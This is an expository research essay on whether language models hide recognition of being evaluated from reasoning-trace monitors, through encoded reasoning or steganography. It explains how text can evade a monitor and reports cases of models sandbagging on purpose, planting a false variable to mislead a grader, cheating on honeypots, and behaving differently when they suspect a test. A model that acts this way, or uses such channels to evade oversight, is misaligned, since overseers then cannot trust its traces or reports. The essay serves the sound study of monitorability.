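# Encoded reasoning and steganography as ways to hide evaluation awareness in AI reasoning traces

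## Test recognition, reasoning traces and text that hides information

Before AI developers release a language model, they test how it behaves in staged situations where it could cause harm. The results mean less if the model can tell that a situation is staged, since it may then act differently from how it would in real use. Evaluators therefore look for signs that the model has noticed, mainly in the reasoning it writes before its answer. However, ordinary text like this can be written to hide information, a practice called steganography. In principle, a model could use it to note in its reasoning that it is being tested, and evaluators who read every word would still miss the note.

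In one simulated test, Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which the model decides against blackmail and its reasoning never mentions that the scenario might be a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model gave an ethical justification for refusing.

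The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They had trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction presumably means that the description captured more of what was in the activation. For the blackmail transcript, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions sometimes invent details, and nobody can check them against what the model believed, because that belief can't be observed. Still, they make it hard to assume that a model suspects nothing just because its trace mentions no suspicion. Anthropic accepts in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that a model may suspect a test without saying so.

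### Reading traces for signs of recognition

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a model can break a hard problem into easier steps by writing down intermediate results and using them later. The text it writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends that developers monitor traces for the intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe it as common practice to have another language model review an AI agent's actions, its trace or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability"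 to mean how well people can tell, from such evidence, what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its current input is a test rather than real use. In a publication covered by Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI described the cues that models recognise as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke a particular behaviour. Each generation of models notices more of these cues.

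To measure evaluation awareness, researchers usually give the traces to a judge, a language model with a rubric, which flags every trace that explicitly states recognition. The share of flagged traces is the verbalised rate. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) had their judge distinguish statements that somebody is evaluating the model from statements that the prompt looks like a test question. In traces from the open model Qwen3.5-27B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the judge found that 34.5% said the prompt looked like a test question and none said that somebody was evaluating the model. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, 0.5% mentioned a test question and 14.0% mentioned being evaluated. A single "rate of evaluation awareness" for that model would therefore depend heavily on which statements the evaluator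 counted.

The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly comparable real use of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. According to Infobae, the models stated that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and, mistakenly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to what the models thought the test was measuring. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the sample of models was small, but the result suggests that a model might have to keep in mind what a test is measuring as well as the fact that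 it is being tested.

If we ignore false alarms, the verbalised rate is *v* = *r* × *s*, where *r* is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and *s* is the share of those runs in which it says so in a way the judge catches. Since *s* is at most 1, *v* is a lower bound on *r*. A hypothetical model that recognises 60% of tests and mentions half of those has a verbalised rate of 30%. If its successor recognises 80% and mentions a tenth of those, its rate is 8%, so it appears less aware even though it recognises more tests.

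Something like this may have happened with Claude. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when asked after an interaction, but mentioned them far less often unprompted. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The Risk Report also discusses a possible motive for concealment. A misaligned model might deliberately underperform in a test to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

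### Four places where the recognition could be

When the judge flags nothing, the recognition may be absent, or it may be somewhere the judge does not look. Take an invented case. An AI agent has the job of freeing up space on a company's shared drive. In a folder marked for deletion it finds a report of a safety fault in one of the company's products. It keeps the report and tells the user. The trace behind that decision could take any of these forms:

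1. The model states the recognition plainly. "Four files, and one of them happens to be incriminating. This is probably a test of whether I delete it. I'll keep it and tell the user."
2. The wording hints at it. "Four files, and one of them happens to be incriminating. That's rather convenient, so I should be careful. I'll keep it and tell the user."
3. Innocuous text encodes it. "Four files, one of them a fault report. Someone may still need that one. I'll keep it and tell the user." Suppose that the model had several equally natural ways to phrase the middle sentence, and that its choice among them marks the input as a test for any reader who knows the code.
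4. The model never writes it. The trace is the same as in the third case, word for word, but the phrasing carries nothing. If the recognition affects the decision, it does so through the activations alone.

Any competent judge flags the first trace. Whether a judge flags the second depends on the rubric, and there is a little evidence on how much a strict rubric misses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a conservative judge that has only a few grades with a more permissive one that scores up to 100, on traces from the open model Olmo3 Think. About 95% of their disagreements concerned passages about the model's persona or the nature of the task that made no reference to evaluation. The permissive judge gave these near-maximal scores, while the strict judge excluded them. The small remainder had wording like "the user might be testing me", which both judges recognised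 but graded differently. A strict rubric therefore does not seem to miss many half-stated suspicions in this model's traces. However, the comparison does not cover hints that never mention testing, such as "that's rather convenient".

The third and fourth traces look the same on the page. They differ in whether the wording depends on the recognition, which a reader who sees only one trace and lacks the code cannot determine. Researchers call evaluation awareness verbalised when the model states in the trace that it recognises the evaluation, and unverbalised when it recognises the evaluation but does not state this. In practice, the second term covers both the third and fourth cases, because a judge cannot tell them apart. Donnelly and colleagues define it a little more narrowly, as an internal state of recognition that does not cause the model to produce tokens acknowledging the evaluation.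 It is debatable whether a coded mark counts as acknowledgement. The blackmail transcript easily fits the fourth description. Placing it under the third would require evidence of a code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report none.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard illustration of hidden messages comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who presented it at a conference in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he reads every one. A letter in cipher would give them away, because a cipher hides what a message means but shows that there is a secret. They need a letter that reads like news from home and also carries the plan. Simmons called this hidden path a subliminal channel. In steganography, the harmless-looking letter is called the cover text.

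How well such a scheme works depends on how closely letters with a hidden message resemble letters without one. Christian Cachin defined this resemblance mathematically in 1998. Let *P* be the probability distribution of ordinary letters and *Q* that of letters with a hidden message. Their relative entropy, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)], summed over all possible letters *x*, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Cachin called a scheme ε-secure if *D* is at most ε. When *D* is zero, no warden who only reads the letters can do better than guess whether one hides a message. This guarantee doesn't cover a warden who also interferes, for instance by copying out each letter in his own words.

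In a reasoning trace, the monitor is Simmons's warden, and both prisoners are the same model at an earlier and a later point in its own text. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) describe the model as passing information "to its future self". Simmons's prisoners have to agree on a code before their arrest, but a model has no partner to agree with. Skaf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at a task, can teach it to write a code and respond to it at the same time.

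### Messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning

Hiding a known message in text, as a prisoner might hide "Tuesday, midnight" in a letter, is much easier than reasoning within the hidden text, where each hidden step builds on the one before. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) bases its terminology on this difference. One of its tasks illustrates the difference by requiring a model to keep a running total of some numbers and retain only the remainder after division by 3. For the numbers 4, 7 and 2, the totals are 4, 11 and 13, and the remainders are 1, 2 and 1.

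In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies the values 1, 2, 1, and the model hides them in an answer to an unrelated question without computing anything in hidden form. In encoded reasoning, the model works out the remainders itself and writes them in a form that people cannot read, but it does not disguise the text as something else. In steganographic reasoning, the model answers the unrelated question, hides each remainder it computes in the answer, and reads the hidden values back to compute the next ones. Schulz and colleagues found steganographic reasoning much harder for models to learn than the other two abilities.

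A note that the current input is a test would be a short message, a single yes or no. A note about what the test seems to measure would be longer, but it would still be a message if the model had already worked that out. The model would need steganographic reasoning only if it had to reason through the question in its trace while disguising that reasoning.

Other papers use these words differently. Skaf and colleagues call a trace steganographic if the monitor does not detect the reasoning and the text is load-bearing, meaning the model uses those particular tokens to reach its result. In one of their experiments, a small model had to follow a coin through a series of flips. During training the researchers penalised the words "Heads" and "Tails" in its trace, and the model began writing "R" and "L" instead. The monitor only searched for forbidden strings, so it found nothing. To test whether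 the letters mattered, the researchers started the trace with a fixed letter regardless of the coin's real state, and accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The trace therefore meets both conditions and counts as steganography by their definition. But it is still plainly about coin flips, and a person would probably work out the substitution quickly. Schulz and colleagues therefore class it with encoded reasoning, and say elsewhere in the same paper that such reasoning stays legible.

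| What the model does | Term in Schulz and colleagues | Term in Skaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a value it already has in ordinary-looking text | Steganographic messaging | Steganographic communication, when the recipient is another model |
| Computes step by step in unreadable text, without disguise | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic, if the monitor misses it and the text is load-bearing |
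| Computes step by step inside text that appears to be about something else | Steganographic reasoning | Steganographic, on the same two conditions |

When a paper reports that models have learned "steganographic" reasoning, the models may only have swapped some words for others. The term "encoded reasoning" is also used inconsistently. Skaf and colleagues note that Greenblatt and co-authors earlier used it for what Skaf and colleagues call steganographic. The finer division of Schulz and colleagues is better suited to the question of hidden test recognition, because an evaluator who sees a page of gibberish at least knows that something is wrong. Both sets of terms still depend on the monitor. Skaf and colleagues say that reasoning hidden from one monitor may be plain to a stronger one, and Schulz and colleagues count an output as covert when GPT-5-mini rates its suspiciousness at 3 or less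 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The words in a trace can also be irrelevant to the model's answer in more than one way. Skaf and colleagues call a trace vacuous if it does nothing to help the model. They call reasoning internalised if the model uses the computation it performs while writing, but the choice of words makes no difference. A suspicion of being tested that is internalised in this way would fall under the fourth item on the list above.

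People also easily confuse encoded traces with unfaithful ones. An encoded trace contains the real reasoning in a form that its readers cannot follow but that somebody with the code could recover. An unfaithful trace gives reasons that did not produce the answer, and it may not contain the real reasoning in any form. In a small example of an influence that the text does not mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, in instructions that also revealed that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers altered its activations to turn "reward" into "penalty", it gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the reward had influenced its earlier answers.

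The ethical justification in the blackmail transcript is unfaithful in this sense if Opus 4.6 refused because it suspected a test. If it would have refused on ethical grounds anyway, the justification is only incomplete, because it omits that suspicion. The transcript alone doesn't show which is true, and neither would require encoded reasoning.

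## Evidence that models recognise tests without writing it down

Researchers can't estimate from one blackmail transcript how often a model notices a test and leaves this out of its trace. They need a second measure of recognition to compare with the verbalised rate. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model after the interaction.

### Asking the model afterwards

The UK AI Security Institute measured how often Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations, both when asked and unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues take the results from an Anthropic system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. When the researchers asked, Opus 4.5 identified evaluation contexts in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

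The answers may give a rough estimate of *r*, the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If so, *s*, the share of those runs in which it writes this in its trace, drops from about 88% (11.0/12.5) to about 5% (2.3/45.5). An evaluator who looked only at the traces would think that recognition had become almost five times rarer when, judging by the answers, it had become more than three times as common.

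Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness improved on that of Opus 4.5, but calls this result "confounded by additional internal and external analysis", which suggested that the new model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. The passage is quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two weaknesses of follow-up questions. A model that looks back over a whole transcript can connect cues that it had not connected while working, so it may recognise the test only because it was asked. It may also answer dishonestly. The first problem would make 45.5% too high as an estimate of recognition during the task, and the second could make it too low. False alarms could also inflate the figure, since a model that called every transcript a test would score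 100%. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and co-authors in which frontier models sorted transcripts into tests and real use well above chance, so such answers generally contain some information. The exact value of *s* for Opus 4.6 is still unreliable. The opposite movement of the two rates is stronger evidence, because whatever distorts the answers presumably distorted them for both models.

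In other work, the institute also distinguishes noticing a test from mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, play a research assistant inside an AI company, and looked for sabotage of safety research. They analysed both the models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so, which could differ if a model had the ability but rarely used it unprompted.

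A model may mention tests less often without concealing anything. The commentary on the Opus 4.6 card predicts that future Opus models will recognise tests better and mention that recognition less often, partly for strategic reasons and partly because it will be too obvious to need deliberation. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the rates of recognition and mention alone.

Models may also write down some recognition that outsiders never see, because developers can show users a summary of a trace instead of the raw text. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares raw traces with summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 on a task that contained a note about a donation. Another Claude model scored each version for evaluation awareness from 1 to 7. It found clear awareness in 5.1% of the raw traces but only 2.6% of the summaries. For weak signs, such as a remark that the prompt was an attempt at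 manipulation, the figures were 53% and 29%.

Researchers can also detect that a model is inclined to mention a test in runs where it does not mention one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a method by Aranguri (2026) that inserts a test-aware sentence at a sentence boundary in the output and measures the probability the model assigns to it. This method distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with 10 to 100 times fewer samples of the model's output. The signal was present before the model had written any reasoning, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* infers that the prompt largely determines how likely a model is to mention a test. If so, a trace that does not mention a test may come from a model that was fairly likely to mention one but by chance did not.

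### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed the blackmail transcript with natural language autoencoders, a method that does not involve questioning the model. It starts from a single activation *h*, recorded at one token, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. One trained copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one token, and writes a description of *h*. A second trained copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of *h*. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the expected squared distance, *L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

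The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, FVE = 1 − *L*/E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructions therefore miss 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations, so a description that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

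This objective does not reward true statements. One description, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The Decoder reports accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur in the descriptions of several tokens, so they look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. However, they could only check claims about the text in front of the model, not claims that the model suspects a test.

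They therefore tested it indirectly, by changing factors that should raise or lower the model's suspicion. They first compared transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use. From each transcript, they drew 50 random tokens of the model's response and had a grader look for signs of test recognition in the 50 corresponding descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader flagged at least one description. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

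The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as their approximate noise level. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned recognising a test.

The count of ten evaluations is less reliable than it seems, because it depends on the 5% threshold. Two flagged transcripts out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation that only just passes 5% may not differ from real use. Counting a transcript as aware after a single flag also magnifies small grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. However, the rates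 were also low in the researchers' other samples of real use.

In the blackmail evaluation, the only one of the 16 in which stated recognition exceeded 5%, recognition appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own words. The statement took up a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 could easily miss it. But even tokens right next to the statement had descriptions without any sign of awareness, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave to future work to explain. They warn that a measured rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

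Their two other manipulations support that use. In one, they steered the model by adding a list of numbers to its activations as it ran. They obtained the list by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt that announced a test. Steering towards "test" raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, including on exams where the model never mentions testing. In the other, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was the same or lower after every rewrite, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

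So the descriptions seem to respond to how much a situation looks like a test, but they cover two different kinds of recognition. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, one description that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format". On the blackmail evaluation, another read "this is a safety evaluation context". The SWE-bench description suggests only that the model recognised a familiar format, which it could do without any idea that somebody was checking for misconduct. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a study of 37 open-weight models (models whose parameters anybody can download) in which the models' apparent ability to detect tests largely followed the format of the benchmark.

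*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Opus 4.6, which suggests that a model's internal recognition of a test can affect its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed several internal representations of evaluation awareness during automated audits. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above that of Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The others had much smaller effects, as did random controls. But suppressing the representation with the larger effect also made the model mention tests less often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unwritten recognition from the effect of writing about tests less.

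Some evidence is reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit and found almost no test recognition, either stated or measured, in six of nine alignment evaluations, even without steering. If their method is reliable, Opus 4.6 went through many safety tests without noticing, or at least without any thought about being tested that the method could detect.

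In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros, which are small reusable pieces of program code. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script falsely indicating that it had not. Nothing in the text it wrote explained why. According to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone can read the false variable in the script, but the only evidence for the motive comes from the descriptions.

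Other tools read activations with less compute. A linear probe, for instance, uses one direction in the activations to separate tests from real use, although Donnelly and colleagues found such probes unreliable when they checked them against a known label.

### Comparing tests with real use

If recognising a test matters, models may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked for this difference in AI agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records. In tests, the six models they studied usually stated that they were being tested, yet they respected warnings less often than in real use.

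The direction of the gap is surprising if one expects a model to behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1%, with a much higher rate in runs that guessed the purpose correctly and a much lower rate in runs that suspected malicious instructions. Such a mistake could do harm, because an agent that takes a warning for a fake instruction planted to distract it may decide to ignore it.

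By itself, this is only a correlation. Harder cases may both confuse the model about the purpose and make it fail. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested how performance changed when they told the agent different things about its situation. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference.

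They conclude that awareness of a test does not necessarily change behaviour. That is fair, but the result does not show how much recognition matters in a model that doesn't already recognise the test. These models already wrote that they were in a test in more than half of the test cases, so the extra sentence would have added no new information in most runs. A better trial would add the sentence to a test that models rarely recognise.

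Unverbalised recognition could have occurred in the test runs where the model never said it recognised the test, which made up about 16% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. If models also did worse in those runs than in real use, possible causes would include an unstated suspicion of being tested and any remaining difference in difficulty. When models did state their recognition, they showed little sign of strategic concealment. They wrote down what they thought the test was for, were often wrong, and scored worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

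OpenAI's newer models may not share Opus 4.6's decline in verbalised evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

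The author, peralice, calls the work very tentative and did it in a couple of days. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only one change of wording, chosen as the most telling from an earlier post, in an environment where the model was known to cheat. The line is also far more blatant than the cues in a normal test. The post's title originally called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment and is no longer sure the description is true.

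On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots that peralice works on, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated. This is what we would expect from a model that avoids cheating mainly when it recognises a honeypot. However, one ordinary task is very little evidence, and cheating rates alone don't show whether the model wrote down its suspicion.

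The Fable result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found that announcing an evaluation had no significant effect. The line in the Fable experiment says that the benchmark measures "agent behaviour", which is already a strong hint about the objective. The models and tasks also differed, and Fable 5.1 kept cheating when given the same line.

### Editing what the trace says about tests

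It is still unclear whether writing the recognition down affects the model. Researchers can test this by changing the trace. Schoen and co-authors, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, did so in a 2025 study of covert actions, in which a model secretly pursues something it shouldn't. They examined models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one example, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its trace, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of those to wrong ones.

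The Decoder reports that covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed statements of test awareness from the traces, and less frequent when they added them. The statements therefore affected the model's behaviour, at least to some extent. If the recognition in the activations had been enough to prevent covert actions, removing the statements should have changed nothing. This matters for hidden messages because a model has little reason to hide a thought in its trace if it would act the same way without writing it.

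Adding a sentence about a test may alert a model that had suspected nothing, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the hint rather than the model's own recognition. Deleting mentions of a test avoids this problem but may be incomplete. The traces in the same study contained odd words such as "marinade" and "watchers", often with several meanings, which makes it harder to be sure that every mention was removed.

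A 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found contrary evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes two methods they used on open-weight reasoning models. In the on-policy method, they compared traces the models had produced themselves. In the off-policy method, they supplied part of the trace and had the model continue from it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, injecting or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the models' answers.

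The difference doesn't seem to come down to whether models are open-weight or OpenAI's closed ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that stated awareness goes along with safer behaviour across models and causes more refusals on the FORTRESS benchmark in Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The behaviour being tested may matter more, because whether to deceive somebody or refuse a request depends a good deal on who might be watching, while the answer to an exam question doesn't. This remains a guess until someone tries the same edits on the same tasks in both groups of models.

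Models can change their behaviour without stating that they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* both describe experiments in which models learned about the design of evaluations from artificial documents during training, and afterwards scored as safer on benchmarks without mentioning a test. The models may have recognised the tests silently, or the documents may have taught them how a safe model answers, with no recognition involved.

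### Whether the wording carried any of it

None of these experiments found test recognition encoded in a trace, and most could not have done so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations, which can represent a suspicion whether or not it affects the wording. Schoen and co-authors edited plain statements. The comparisons of behaviour don't examine wording. The follow-up question comes closest to checking for a code, because a model rereading its own text could in principle find a mark it had left there. But Opus 4.6 could also have recognised the scenario from the cues that were there the first time, so its answers can be explained without a code. Evidence for a code would have to show that, among traces that don't mention a test, the wording differs depending on whether the model recognised one.

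The measuring instrument itself developed something like a code in early experiments, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the preparatory training on summaries. In some runs, the verbaliser's descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, so the text was carrying information between the two copies that people could not read. The researchers added the preparatory training partly for this reason. They then tested the finished system by paraphrasing its descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The garbled text arose between a writer and a reader trained together solely to pass information through text, and it was easy to spot, whereas a message hidden in an innocuous trace would not be.

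## What a model would have to write down, and what it can keep internal

A hidden message is useful to a model only if the model will need the information later and has no other way to get it. The agent that is clearing a shared drive and suspects a test might carry forward a flag, the bare fact that "this is a test". It might also carry forward a guess at the objective, such as "they want to see whether I delete evidence", and a multi-step plan based on that guess. The guess can matter more than the flag, as it did for Hsu and Arnesen's agents.

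### The size of each message

In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a measure of how much information a message holds. If a message can take several values, and value *i* has probability *pᵢ*, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A flag that tells a reader whether an input is a test carries one bit of information if half of all inputs are tests, because both answers are then equally likely. If only one input in ten is a test, the entropy falls to −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or an average of about 0.47 bits per input, because a reader who always guessed "not a test" would usually be right. The model would still have to choose between two wordings in each trace.

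Specifying one of eight equally likely objectives takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Specifying a plan of ten steps, each chosen from 32 equally likely actions, takes 10 × log₂ 32 = 50 bits. Real plans would probably need fewer, because each action limits what can sensibly come next. If only four actions made sense at each step, all equally likely, the plan would take 20 bits. That is still much longer than a flag, and harder to fit into a few innocuous sentences.

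These figures assume that the reader has only the probabilities. But the reader is the same model a little later, and it may still have the prompt. If the prompt is enough to work out that this is a test, the entropy of the flag given the prompt is zero, and a note would add no information. Writing down the plan would also add none if the model would arrive at the same plan again from the prompt.

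However, a model may be able to work something out in principle but not in time. The millionth digit of π has zero entropy for anyone who knows what π is, but most people would still want to look it up. So a model might write something down either because it would otherwise lose the information or because it can't redo the computation when it needs the result.

### Why the flag can stay internal

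Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. In each layer, attention lets a token use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Suppose that in layer 30 the model infers from cues in the prompt that it is being tested. From layer 31 upwards, every later token can use that result, even if no word in the trace expresses it. The prompt also remains available, so the model can recognise the same cues again at any later token.

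This may explain why a model's inclination to mention a test can be measured before it has written any reasoning. It also fits the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that activations showed signs of recognition at randomly chosen tokens of responses that never mentioned a test.

Models often write down that they are being evaluated, even if they could keep this internal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra stated in its trace that it was being evaluated. The rate may be higher at the highest setting because longer traces gave Astra more opportunities to mention the test, whether or not mentioning it helped.

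### When the information would be lost

An agent on a long task can fill up its context, the text it can process at once. The software running it may then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. If this removes the cues that the agent is being tested, the activations computed from them are usually lost too, and the agent can then detect the test only from evidence in the remaining text.

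Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much the handling of context can matter. In this benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar games and has to discover their rules and goals. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning state between calls. The saved reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because the adapter also raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The rest presumably comes from other ways the adapter manages context.

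Information can also get lost when an agent hands work to another instance of the same model, because the second instance receives only text and none of the first one's activations. The second instance can recognise the test for itself if that text includes the original cues. If the text includes only an instruction such as "keep the fault report", the second instance can act on the first one's conclusion without having any information about the test.

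A mark in the wording of a trace works poorly in either situation. It is useless if the software discards the trace or doesn't pass it on. A summary would preserve the trace's meaning but change its wording, so a plain statement would be more likely to survive than a coded one. For its flag to last, a model would have to put it in text that the software keeps word for word, such as a file or a message to the other instance.

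Developers could also remove the need for text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that letting agents exchange latents (internal activations) could quickly make their communication much harder to monitor. One agent could then pass a flag or a whole plan to another without writing any text.

### When one forward pass is not enough

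Information in a standard transformer only moves up through the layers, so a result from layer 30 can't go back to layer 29. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can fit, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token. That token enters at the first layer, and the calculation can continue from there.

A long problem may not need many consecutive steps. For example, the order of the numbers doesn't matter when a model finds the remainder of a sum after division by 3, so it can process them in parallel and combine the results in a few steps, however long the list is. Such problems belong to a class called TC⁰, which is roughly the set of problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length, if the layers can get wider and each element can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Schulz and colleagues point out that a transformer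 can do this sum across token positions without writing anything, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used its written reasoning.

They therefore also used a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. The order of the moves matters here, but neighbouring moves can still be combined in pairs, then those pairs combined, and so on. This takes about 5 rounds for 24 moves and 10 for 1,000. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, as the class NC¹ allows.

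The shell game is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. According to a standard but unproven conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every length. If so, any given transformer can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and must write down intermediate positions to follow longer games.

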